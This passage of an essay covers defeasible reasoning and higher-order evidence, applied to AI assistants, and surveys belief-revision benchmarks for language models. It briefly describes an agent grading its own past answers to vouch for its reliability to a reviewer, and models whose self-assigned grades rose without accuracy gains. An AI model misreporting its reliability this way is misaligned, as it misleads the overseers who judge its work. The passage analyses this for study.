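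Miller responds that no version of conditionalization takes an experience as its input. Each needs something outside the rule to turn the experience into new credences, so the objection is not specific to finer partitions. This is a fair defence of Jeffrey, but it confirms that the rule is only part of a theory of learning from experience. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives a simple example of what the rest of the theory must do. If you know that a tablecloth is green but are unsure about the lighting, seeing the cloth may directly affect only your views about the lighting. That will not be the case if you know the lighting but not the colour. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* similarly rejects Weisberg's example as an objection to Jeffrey's rule, but concludes that this makes the problem of inputs more pressing.

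In its simple form, Gallow's rule never changes the credence in the background theory. If trick lighting were twice as likely to make the cube look red as not, a red appearance should make Sabeen more suspicious of the lighting, but under the simple rule her suspicion stays the same. The result can also depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Gallow removes this dependence by keeping the original credences and the whole body of evidence, and recalculating from them whenever new evidence arrives. An assistant that overwrites its old credences cannot do this.

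### What a bare credence leaves out

An assistant that stores only "open: 0.6" doesn't have enough information to update when it learns that the driver was on another bridge. The odds should go up by a factor of 9 if the driver's report contributed to the 0.6, and stay the same if it did not. A full probability distribution over the bridge, the page and the driver contains this information, so the problem is not a defect of Bayesianism. The information is lost when the assistant reports a single confidence figure or saves one for later use.

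An assistant could keep a simple record of how much each source contributes to the log-odds. In natural logarithms, the prior contributes 0.41, the live page adds 2.20 and the driver subtracts 2.20, for a total of 0.41, or a credence of 0.6. If the page turns out to be frozen, the assistant changes the page's entry to zero, and the total falls to −1.79, or a credence of 0.14. Rebutting evidence adds an entry with the opposite sign, whereas undercutting evidence shrinks an existing entry. Each source needs a separate entry, except that sources that copy one another must share one. A sum of separate entries does not work for signal lamps whose meanings depend on each other.

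In this record, the argument structure shows which claims depend on which others. Pollock also wanted it to determine how strong a conclusion is, but the probabilistic view does this better. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest premise or step, as does the weakest-link principle in ASPIC+. Suppose an assistant's conclusion about the bridge depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90 per cent likely. The weakest link has a strength of 0.9, but the probability that all ten assumptions are true is only about 0.35. The weakest-link rule can therefore make a long argument look much safer than it is.

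Pollock also denies that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more strongly than either alone. Yet the Bayesian credence rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when a live page and an independent cyclist both support "open". Pollock's view is right for the navigation app that copies the page, but too strict for the cyclist. The 2001 theory treats defeaters in a more probabilistic way, since a defeater too weak to defeat an inference can still reduce the strength of its conclusion. A vague rumour of a freeze would then remove some of the page's support, instead of all or none.

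The two approaches also describe changes in statistical evidence differently. Suppose the bridge is open on 90 per cent of days but only 60 per cent of windy days, and today is windy. For Pollock, the second figure undercuts the inference from the first because it comes from more specific information about today. A Bayesian starts at 90 per cent and moves to 60 per cent on learning about the wind. Both rely on the lower figure, but Pollock's description also shows that the assistant should stop explaining its answer with "it's open nine days out of ten". An assistant that had updated only its credence might keep giving users that explanation.

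## Warnings about one's own reasoning: withdraw, keep or check

The discoveries so far have mostly been about sources, such as a page that froze or a driver who was on another bridge. An assistant can also learn something about itself, such as that it often makes mistakes on the kind of problem it has just solved. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence and disagree about whether it should make a thinker withdraw a conclusion that was in fact well reasoned. The question is practical for AI systems because a developer can make withdrawal a rule.

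In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) describes a volunteer in a drug trial. The experimenters give the volunteer a practice puzzle in which all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and ask what must be true of Ferdinand. The volunteer correctly answers only that he is not a bull, because if he were, he would be a fierce bull. The experimenters then reveal that the volunteer's coffee contained the drug, which ruins this kind of reasoning in 80 per cent of people, who feel normal and defend absurd answers with complete confidence. The other 20 per cent, including this volunteer, are immune.

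Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident anyway. It would be unreasonable to bet heavily on the answer, and if the problem had been to work out the right dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong to prescribe it without asking someone else to check. People Christensen has met disagree widely about how confident the volunteer should be, with views ranging from fully confident to no more than 20 per cent. Twenty per cent is slightly worse than chance, since a random pick from the four answers would be right 25 per cent of the time.

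### Is it undercutting?

The warning resembles an undercutting defeater because it casts doubt on how the volunteer got from the puzzle to the answer, and is hardly a reason to think that Ferdinand is a bull. But Pollock held that nothing can undercut a deductive reason, and the puzzle's premises guarantee the answer even if the coffee was drugged. ASPIC+ has the same limit, because no argument can attack a strict step. An engine that recorded the answer as following strictly from the premises would keep it despite any information about the drug.

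One reply is that the volunteer's real reason was only that the answer seemed to follow. The drug would then undercut that reason, as red lamps undercut a wall's appearance as evidence of its colour. Christensen objects that, on this view, anyone who found a fallacy compelling would have a good reason to believe its conclusion. The idea still works well for record-keeping in software. A designer can record "the assistant's derivation produced this answer" as a defeasible reason and store the derivation with it. A warning can then undercut the recorded reason, and a checker can inspect the derivation.

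Richard Feldman distinguished higher-order evidence from ordinary undercutting differently. Learning that an object is lit by red lamps leaves intact the general connection between looking red and being red, whereas higher-order evidence suggests that the evidence was never connected to the conclusion. Christensen replies that ordinary undercutting can also remove the connection. Suppose a witness saw a yellow Hummer near a murder, and Jocko is known for driving one. If it turns out that Jocko lost the car a month earlier, yellow Hummers are no longer connected to him.

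On Christensen's account, higher-order evidence is distinctive because the thinker has to set aside, or "bracket", reasons that are still good. Suppose a juror finds the case against Jocko overwhelming, then learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the evidence equally well. The juror can weigh everything, including this new fact, and will find that it no longer points to Jocko over his twin. Suppose the juror instead learns that someone gave them a drug that distorts judgements about which explanation is best. The evidence against Jocko is as strong as before, and the juror may even see that it is, but can't trust that impression.

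The effect of such a warning therefore depends on who receives it. A friend who solves the Ferdinand puzzle while drinking plain coffee can know about the volunteer's drug and still be certain of the answer. Likewise, a warning about one model's record on a task gives a second model no reason to drop the same conclusion if it reached that conclusion independently and isn't prone to the same errors. But news that a status page is frozen should affect everyone who relied on the page.

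The effect can also differ for the same person over time. On Sunday, a scientist can be confident that if Monday's experiment gives a certain result, her hypothesis is true, even if someone drugs her breakfast on Monday. But if she gets both the result and the news about the drug on Monday, she should not be confident. A power surge that miscalibrated her instrument would cause no such mismatch, because she would have discounted the result on Sunday too. Christensen does not think the drug case refutes conditionalization, since the scientist also learns on Monday that it is now Monday.

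DiPaolo adds a further difference in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*. The freeze takes support away from "open" because that is what the page listed. An assistant that had seen the same listing but concluded "closed" from a driver's report would lose no support for its conclusion. But the thin air around Aisha, the pilot calculating her fuel, would count against her conclusion whatever the result.

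These differences are a good reason to treat higher-order evidence as a separate kind of defeater, if it defeats at all. When the conclusion is a logical truth, probability theory makes it hard even to describe how such evidence could defeat it. A logical truth has probability 1 on any evidence, so conditionalizing on the news that one has taken a reasoning-impairing drug cannot lower it. Christensen holds that even a perfect reasoner should lose confidence when given strong but misleading evidence of being impaired. Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to agree about ordinary people but denies it about ideal reasoners.

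### Three positions on a misleading warning

Christensen, Feldman and Sophie Horowitz hold that the warning defeats the belief. If Aisha kept believing that she had enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably didn't support this, she would be in a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia, the equivalent in belief of acting against one's better judgement. Most people find this combination of beliefs absurd, and a pilot who relied on it to take off for Hawaii would be reckless.

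This position faces a problem because the volunteer's premises still entail the answer, and a rational person presumably ought to believe what their evidence entails. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) argues that the correct rules would then conflict, one requiring belief and another suspended judgement. Writing an exception for drugged thinkers into the first rule only postpones the conflict, because someone could be warned about their use of the amended rule. Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* defends higher-order defeat against problems of this kind. Christensen accepts the conflict. On his view, losing confidence is the best response available, but the volunteer still falls short of a genuine ideal, much as someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve suffering has still broken it.

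Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, argues that a rational agent would not accept the misleading warning in the first place, because mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. This thesis follows if akrasia, here holding a belief one thinks irrational, is itself irrational. For example, suppose that a thinker's evidence requires a certain belief, but that misleading testimony could make it rational to think the belief irrational. Keeping the belief would be akratic, and dropping it would violate the requirement, so the thinker would have no rational option. Titelbaum concludes that no body of evidence, taken as a whole, can be misleading about what rationality requires. Claire Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) starts from a similar puzzle and rejects this solution.

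The thesis covers only truths about rationality that a person could know without observation. Aisha could still rationally misjudge which situation she is in, for example because a gauge is broken. But if she reasoned correctly from her gauges, then on this view she should drop her doubt about the reasoning and keep her belief about the fuel. Likewise, when two equally well-informed people disagree, whichever of them judged the evidence correctly should stand firm. This is a coherent standard for judging people afterwards, but it is nearly useless as a rule for a machine to follow, because the 80 per cent of volunteers with wrong answers would apply it as confidently as the 20 per cent with right ones.

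According to the third position, the belief and the self-criticism can both be justified. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio imagines Lobelia, who is working through real forensic cases in a mountain hut. Through flawless reasoning, she concludes that Penelope committed a crime. A friend who specialises in expedition medicine then examines her and tells her, wrongly, that thin air is impairing her judgement. Lobelia keeps her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it, because she can see this from the evidence and the altitude has no bearing on Penelope's guilt.

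On this view, Lobelia's fault is her disposition to dismiss a credible medical warning, because she would also dismiss it on the many occasions when it was right. Lasonen-Aarnio judges a disposition by how well it does across the relevant range of cases, compared with the best alternatives the person could feasibly have had. So Lobelia can hold a good belief and still deserve criticism for how she holds on to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Brian Weatherson among those who also separate the two levels. For them, Aisha's belief about the fuel should follow her gauges, while her belief about her own reasoning should follow her altimeter.

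The camps have become less distinct since 2010. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), Christensen argues that akrasia is sometimes rational. The encyclopedia gives an example that has persuaded several philosophers. Chloe glances at a clock without markings whose minute hand is at 20 past. She should think 20 past is the most likely time and give some credence to 19 and 21 past. But if the hand is really at 19 or 21, her evidence supports less credence in "20 past" than she has. She can therefore work out that her credence may be too high and is certainly not too low, yet lowering it would not make her more accurate.

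### Bootstrapping and Independence

Horowitz's main objection to separating the levels is that it seems to let a thinker prove her own reliability without independent evidence. Suppose Aisha does ten fuel calculations at an altitude where pilots are right only half the time. She believes each conclusion, so she records each calculation as correct. An impaired pilot has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so her log looks like overwhelming evidence that thin air doesn't affect her, although she has never checked a result against the fuel in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. An AI agent would be doing it too if it graded its own past answers by rereading them, then cited the grades when a reviewer questioned its reliability.

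The usual way to block such reasoning is a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. When two people disagree about a claim P, each must judge how much the other's opinion is worth without using the reasoning that led to their own view of P. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at splitting restaurant bills in their heads get different answers, one $43 and the other $45. The first friend can't reason that since the answer is $43, the other must have slipped. With no independent reason to think that either was tired or careless, both answers deserve about equal credence.

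Thomas Kelly objects that this throws evidence away. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person arrives at 0.2, the other at 0.8, and they compromise on 0.5. This seems to treat good and bad reasoning alike, and two people who had both reasoned badly could become rational just by averaging their mistakes. Christensen replies that Independence is about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's dissent. The person who started at 0.8 has responded properly to the dissent but not to the original evidence.

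Independence also doesn't always require averaging. If someone is 92 per cent confident after allowing for possible mistakes, and an equally good judge then reports 91 per cent, the report is some confirmation that the first person's reasoning was sound, so their confidence should go up. A person's own opinion can't provide this kind of check on itself.

How demanding Independence is depends on its wording. If thinkers needed independent grounds for trusting a belief before keeping it, they would lose nearly all their moral beliefs, because hardly anyone can show that their moral judgment is reliable without relying on moral beliefs. Christensen prefers a version that requires thinkers to revise a belief only to the extent that they have independent grounds for thinking they are mistaken. An assistant that followed this version would not have to withdraw an answer just because a user asked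 "are you sure?", but it would have to respond to evidence that it gets half of similar questions wrong.

Another principle, the Calibration Rule, sets how far to revise. The new credence should equal the reliability the thinker would have expected beforehand, which for Aisha is 50 per cent. Taken literally, the rule ignores whatever else she knows, as does adopting a source's reliability as one's credence. If she filled the tank herself and was 90 per cent confident before reading any gauge, she should go back to 90 per cent.

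Someone who reasons well but then heeds a misleading warning ends up further from the truth. Miriam Schoenfield explains why heeding the warning can still be right by comparing plans. Someone who has to leave home at 10.30 but always runs late is better off planning to leave at 10, although planning to leave at 10.30 would be better for someone who could follow the plan exactly. The question then becomes which policy to adopt, and a designer can compare policies by counting their successes and failures.

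### A rule that obeys every self-criticism

Agolli makes this comparison for AI agents. The software library case has the same structure as Lobelia's, since a reliable evaluator warns an agent about a finding that is in fact sound. Agolli criticizes a rule he calls the veto, under which an agent withdraws any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects.

The best defence of the veto is that an agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either obey them all or ignore them all, and should obey if most are accurate. This defence doesn't depend on settling what rationality requires. A disposition to obey only the accurate warnings would be better, but Lasonen-Aarnio holds that such dispositions "are not normally humanly feasible", because people would need to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. Agolli argues that an AI agent might have such a disposition,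 because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could use an internal signal of good reasoning that the agent's self-assessment can't access.

Suppose an evaluator whose warnings are right nine times in ten has warned about the reasoning behind 1,000 conclusions. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. "Sound" here means that the agent responded competently to the information it had, even if that information was false. For simplicity, assume that all the soundly reasoned conclusions are true and the rest are false. The agent earns one point for keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion, loses one for keeping any other, and scores zero for withdrawing a conclusion.

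An agent that gives up all 1,000 conclusions scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores 100 − 900, or −800. Suppose the signal is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the defective ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present then keeps 95 sound and 45 defective conclusions, and scores +50.

The self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has its own clue, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. It approves a conclusion if the clue is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

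| Signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right 920 times, correctly approving 40 conclusions and correctly rejecting 880. But the veto matters only in the second row, where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. There the self-assessment is wrong 57 times out of 101. If the veto removes that row, the agent keeps 38 sound conclusions and one defective one, and its score falls from 50 to 37. A critic's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when it would overrule the agent, because in those cases another source of information disagrees with it.

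The criticism can still help the agent decide which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent uses the conclusions it keeps in further reasoning, scored as before, and later reports them to other people. An unchecked report also earns one point if the conclusion is sound and loses one if it is defective. For 0.2 points, the agent can instead run a check that detects any defect and stops the report. Checking the 39 conclusions that passed the self-assessment would use 7.8 points to prevent a single bad report, so the agent should report them unchecked, for 37 points. It should check the 101 disputed ones, because reporting them unchecked would earn only 57 − 44 = 13 points, whereas checking them first earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8.

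| What the agent does | Points for keeping | Points for reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys the veto and reports the rest unchecked | 37 | 37 | 74 |
| Keeps by the signal and reports everything unchecked | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Suspends disputed conclusions, checks them and reports those that pass | 37 | 73.8 | 110.8 |
| Keeps by the signal and checks only disputed conclusions | 50 | 73.8 | 123.8 |

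Agolli shows that no policy using the signal and the clue can beat 123.8. The agent in the last row is akratic because it still believes 101 conclusions that it judges unjustified, and it uses that judgement to decide what to check. The row above it isn't among Agolli's policies, but it follows from the same figures and makes the result less paradoxical. Checking the disputed conclusions accounts for 36.8 of the 49.8 points gained over the veto, and believing them in the meantime adds the other 13. A cautious developer could therefore have the agent suspend judgement while the check runs and lose fairly little.

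Agolli argues that trying to avoid the problem by training an agent's conclusions and self-assessments to agree could make the agent worse. He describes an auditing agent that concludes from a shared identifier that someone paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent correctly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. From the outside, this conflict looks the same as the one in the library case, but here the agent should withdraw the conclusion. Training for agreement could fix the agent's reasoning, or it could teach the agent to approve whatever it has concluded. Agolli cites Africa and Ting (2025), in which models' own grades determined their rewards, and the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

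Agolli proposes instead that a negative self-assessment should always prompt scrutiny, but should force withdrawal only if there is evidence that following it improves on what the agent would otherwise keep. Where possible, the designer should include the missing signal among the self-assessment's inputs. In the example, the self-assessment would then be positive for the disputed conclusions, because 57 of the 101 are sound, and the akrasia would disappear. The self-assessment would still need checks of its own, or it would just repeat the agent's conclusions.

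### How much depends on the numbers

The example proves that the veto can do harm, and Agolli claims no more than that. Modest changes to its assumptions reverse the result. If keeping a defective conclusion loses two points instead of one, keeping by the signal scores 95 − 90, or 5, while the veto scores 38 − 2, or 36. The veto scores higher on this measure whenever a defective conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good. False security reports may well exceed that ratio, since they can send engineers looking for vulnerabilities that don't exist.

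The figure of 920 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a self-assessment that rejected every warned conclusion without examining it would be right 900 times. The example therefore shows that a critic can score highly and still judge the disputed cases poorly, so evaluating critics by accuracy alone can mislead. It doesn't show that a critic who is good at identifying the sound cases would judge them poorly.

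Above all, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to appear in a sound case as in a defective one. Nine in ten warned conclusions are defective, so with a weaker signal, keeping the conclusions that show it is no better than withdrawing them all. In the example the signal is 19 times as likely to appear in a sound case. Using a signal present in 90 per cent of sound cases and 10 per cent of defective ones would mean keeping 90 sound and 90 defective conclusions, which gains nothing. Of the 940 conclusions the self-assessment rejects, 880 are defective, so for these the signal must be almost 15 times as likely to appear in a sound case.

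### What models can tell about their own errors

Agolli collects evidence that language models contain information about their errors that they don't report. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from a model's internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. Agolli also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would give up an answer after contrary advice, so this kind of information can affect which answers a model keeps.

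Models' reports about themselves are only sometimes accurate. Jack Lindsey (2025) planted representations of known concepts in models' internal states and asked the models what they noticed. The most capable models succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour did, but only on simple tasks.

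On the scale Orgad and colleagues used, the signal in Agolli's example would score 0.95. A yes-or-no signal that scored 0.85, with equal error rates in sound and defective cases, would keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 defective ones, for a total of −50 points. A developer could do better with a stricter threshold, but the agent would then keep far fewer conclusions. The classifiers also worked poorly on kinds of question that were not in their training data.

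A more basic gap is that all these studies concern whether an answer is correct, while the argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A signal of correctness would favour keeping a true conclusion reached by bad reasoning and dropping a false one reached by good reasoning from a misleading document. Agolli states that no study has yet measured a signal of soundness, or shown that such a signal both guides what a model keeps after a credible warning and stays hidden from the model's self-assessment.

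*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, October 2026) comes closer to soundness, though only for self-assessment. Theron asked four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in steps. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistaken step in each faulty solution without seeing these ratings. Its answers matched a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

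The models' stated confidence barely fell when they made mistakes. At the first mistaken step, average confidence that the solution was on track ranged from 95.1 to 99.9 per cent across the four models. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's first mistakes, and at 1.6 per cent or fewer of the other three models' first mistakes. Even Llama's drops were weak evidence of a mistake, since they also occurred at 4.1 per cent of comparable sound steps. Stated confidence scored between 0.500 and 0.561 at telling sound steps from faulty ones, where 0.5 is chance.

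This is evidence about reasoning as well as answers, because 231 of the 2,017 faulty solutions still ended in the right answer. It supports part of Agolli's argument, the claim that self-assessment misses what it should detect. But Theron did not look for an internal signal that might do better. The models are also small and from 2024, so larger and newer ones may monitor themselves better.

Theron then planted doubts by changing the models' stated confidence. Setting it to 10 per cent rather than 95 per cent at the first mistaken step raised the rate at which the models later corrected themselves by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Planting doubt at sound steps made them abandon good reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. The models could often repair a mistake once made to doubt it, but they also acted on groundless doubts, so a developer who adds automatic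 warnings to such a model needs a detector that raises few false alarms.

To test whether a model has the hidden competence Agolli describes, researchers would need investigations they already knew to be sound or unsound, including some with true conclusions from bad reasoning and some with false conclusions from good reasoning. They would also need warnings that varied independently in accuracy and apparent authority. Agolli proposes two interventions. In the first, researchers keep the warning fixed and strengthen or suppress the candidate signal inside the model. This should change which conclusions the model keeps but not how it assesses itself. In the second, they keep the signal fixed and vary the evaluator's record. This should change the model's self-assessment but, where the signal is strong, not its conclusions.

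## Whether language models suspend judgement when an inference is blocked

When the step that led to a conclusion turns out to fail, a model has to notice the failure and treat the conclusion as unknown instead of concluding the opposite. Psychologists tested people on this in the 1980s, and one of the main tests for language models copies their design.

### The library that may be shut

In *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals*, Ruth Byrne (1989) told one group of people that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. They could conclude that she will study late in the library, that she will not, or that she may or may not, and 96 per cent concluded that she will. Another group also read that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, and only 38 per cent of them drew the same conclusion.

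The added sentence is an undercutting defeater. It reminds readers that an essay will lead her to study in the library only if the library is open, so knowing about the essay is no longer enough to conclude that she will study there. News that the library is shut would be a rebutting defeater, because it would show that she will not study there. Readers have had no such news, and the reminder makes the conclusion less likely only by removing some of the support that the essay gave.

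A third group instead read that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library. This gives her another reason to go and puts no obstacle in her way, and 96 per cent of the group still drew the conclusion. Byrne also tested three other inferences from the same sentences.

| Fact given | Conclusion | No added sentence | Textbook sentence | Opening-hours sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
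| She has an essay | She will study late in the library | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| She will not study late in the library | She has no essay | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| She will study late in the library | She has an essay | 71% | 13% | 54% |
| She has no essay | She will not study late in the library | 46% | 4% | 63% |

The textbook sentence also undercuts an inference, but in the other direction. Someone who knows that she will be in the library can no longer infer that she has an essay, since a textbook would also explain it. The inference from the essay to the library is unaffected. A reader who became more cautious after any new information would not produce this pattern.

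In classical logic, the inferences in the first two rows are valid and no further premise can make them invalid. By that standard, the people who dropped the conclusion made a mistake. But they were right if the sentence about the essay describes only what usually happens. One could also say they rejected a premise, because they realised the sentence should have read "if she has an essay and the library is open". In ASPIC+, that would count as undermining. On either reading that justifies dropping the conclusion, the answer is "may or may not", but someone who takes the original sentence literally can defend "she will".

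### Belief-R

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) turns Byrne's design into Belief-R, a test for language models. The model first reads a conditional and a fact, and chooses between a conclusion, its denial and "may or may not". Then it reads another conditional and chooses again. The model should switch to "may or may not" if the new conditional adds a requirement, like the opening hours, but keep its conclusion if the new one adds an alternative, like the textbook.

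The main score averages a model's accuracy when it should update and when it should not. A model therefore scores 50 if it never changes a correct first answer, or if it switches to "may or may not" whenever it reads anything new. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, which were generally poor at revising their conclusions. Models that were good at updating often dropped conclusions they should have kept. Training or prompting a model to be more likely to withdraw answers could therefore replace one failure with the other.

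More recently, Deveci and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on Belief-R. It scored 49.9, and nearly all of its points came from conclusions it was right to keep, because it almost never revised a conclusion when it should have. The model solved 95.7 per cent of a standard set of school mathematics problems, so it is not generally incompetent. But a result from one model with four billion parameters is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

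One possible explanation is that the model treats every "if" as a strict rule, as classical logic does. Suppose a timetable note says that if the ferry is full, the bus takes the bridge, and that if the bridge is open, the bus takes the bridge. The ferry is full. An assistant that tells a passenger the bus will definitely take the bridge has a valid argument in classical logic but has misunderstood the note. Testing the model on conditionals that include "usually" would help to distinguish a strict reading from a failure to notice the obstacle.

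### What the label "weakener" hides

δ-NLI, which Rudinger and colleagues introduced in 2020, asks a simpler question. A model reads a tentative inference and a further sentence, and says whether the sentence strengthens or weakens the inference. On this test, Qwen3.5-4B scored 82.4 per cent. Recognising that something counts against a conclusion is evidently easier for it than giving the conclusion up.

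The label "weakener" covers both kinds of defeater. "The page has been frozen since Monday" and "a driver has just seen barriers" both weaken the inference that the bridge is open, and can weaken it equally. A model could label both correctly and still respond to the freeze by telling the user that the bridge is closed. The label also covers evidence too weak to justify withdrawing the conclusion, such as a faint rumour of a freeze.

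Another benchmark, DEFREASING (Allaway and McKeown, 2025), tests whether models can work out which properties of a category apply to its members when there are exceptions. Deveci and colleagues compared how benchmarks ranked 12 model configurations, and found that the ranking on their own benchmark, ArgGYM, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking on δ-NLI but −0.38 with the ranking on DEFREASING. All three are tests of "defeasible reasoning", but they can rank models differently, so a model's score on one of them is not a safe guide to how it handles a blocked inference.

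### Confirming and defeating updates

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests the model's verdict as well as the direction of the change. A program generates conversations about things with invented names, so that models cannot answer from memory. For example, a model might read that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. It then receives further facts one at a time. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the information so far supports a hypothesis. In problems about default rules, it also classifies the latest fact as strengthening the support, weakening it or having no effect. The main test set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions, and a program computes the correct answers.

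Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They looked at cases where a model answered "yes" and then received a fact that should either confirm or defeat that answer. The table gives results for six configurations on default rules. The last column covers negative-sounding facts that changed nothing, given after the model had answered "no".

| Model | Correct after a confirming fact | Correct after a defeating fact | Called the defeating fact "weakening" | Called an irrelevant negative fact "weakening" |
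|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 20.4% |

Sadhu and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns confirmation bias. It was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and problem type that they could test, although in one of the 17 it was less than a percentage point. Extended reasoning almost eliminated it for Qwen3-32B on default rules. Models were instructed to output only the answer word, so those without extended reasoning could not work through the rules first, though Gemma 4 31B still did well.

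Some models reportedly recognise a defeating fact but fail to act on it. GPT-5-mini called such facts "weakening" 95.4 per cent of the time but gave the correct verdict only 20.3 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar pattern, but it also called 83.9 per cent of the irrelevant negative facts "weakening", so it was probably reacting to negative wording. The same is probably true of Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini called only 7.1 per cent of the irrelevant negative facts "weakening", which is better evidence that it understood how the defeating facts affected the conclusion.

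In the standard format, the models gave their verdict first and then labelled the fact. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models to test whether the labels depended on the verdicts. Gemma 4 31B then recognised only 26.4 per cent of defeating facts as weakening, down from 97.0 per cent, and Qwen3-32B fell from 80.3 to 41.4 per cent. Much of the apparent recognition therefore came from working out the verdict first. After the reversal, the models still tended to handle confirming facts better than defeating ones, and for most of the six this difference grew. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which had the widest gaps between label and verdict, were not among the six.

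The answer "weakening, but still yes" is inconsistent only if the new fact removes all support for the hypothesis, since evidence can weaken support without removing it. In DERELAB, a "weakening" fact is supposed to change the correct verdict, but the instructions are to judge whether the update weakens the support for the hypothesis, which could reasonably include smaller effects.

### "No" or "unknown"?

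DERELAB is a poor test of suspended judgement because its labels partly merge undercutting and rebutting defeaters. Under the instructions for problems about categories, the model should answer "no" if something explicitly blocks inheritance for the entity, and "unknown" if it cannot determine the answer. By the same rule, an assistant that learned the page was frozen would have to answer "no" when asked whether the bridge is open.

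The convention makes more sense given that the exact question is whether the information supports the hypothesis. If the only reason for a hypothesis has failed, the information does not support it, so "no" is a true answer. But "no" is also the answer when the information supports the opposite, so a model gets no credit for telling the two cases apart.

In the default-rule problems, the program randomly chooses whether a negative update denies that an object has a property or calls the object an exception to the rule. Denying the property is a rebuttal. Calling the object an exception sounds more like undercutting, since it withdraws the object from the rule. But in ordinary English, calling a heavy block an exception to "heavy blocks are normally on the table" usually implies that it is somewhere else. A clearer example of undercutting would be "nobody has checked whether this rule applies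 to block A".

The algorithm that computes the correct answers makes a finer distinction than the instructions do. It marks a property as false if a negative link attaches directly to it, and returns "unknown" if the property merely has no undefeated reasons left for or against it. Suppose tools are generally made of titanium and titanium things are generally light. If we learn that the Zibber is not made of titanium, "made of titanium" is false, but "light" is unknown, because plastic things can be light too.

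GPT-5-mini may also have scored poorly in part because it often answered "unknown" where the answer key had "no". It was right after 99.7 per cent of defeating facts on the category problems, where the instructions say that a blocked inference calls for "no", but after 20.3 per cent on the default rules, where the instructions give no such guidance. Sadhu and colleagues attribute such differences instead to the greater variety of updates in the default-rule problems, which include conflicts between sources.

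A second figure supports the same interpretation. Among default-rule problems in which the correct answer changed between the first question and the last, GPT-5-mini wrongly ended on its original answer only 2 per cent of the time. A model that kept answering "yes" regardless should have done so far more often. Llama 3.1 70B ended on its original answer in 18.9 per cent of these problems, and it answered "unknown" so frequently that Sadhu and colleagues describe it as evasive. Some of those "unknown" answers may have been suspended judgement. GPT-5.1 better fits the pattern of repeating "yes", since it ended on its original answer in 43.3 per cent of these problems. Deciding between these explanations for each model would require counting how many of its wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown".

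Models can also make the opposite mistake and change their answers in response to facts that have no bearing on the hypothesis. In the easier problems about branching categories, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2 per cent of irrelevant updates, while GPT-5.1 did so after 0.9 per cent. GPT-5.1's reluctance to revise is therefore partly useful, and a score averaged as in Belief-R would reflect that. Gemma 4 31B came closest to revising only when it should. It revised after most defeating facts and after only 0.3 per cent of irrelevant ones.

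### Finding the step that failed

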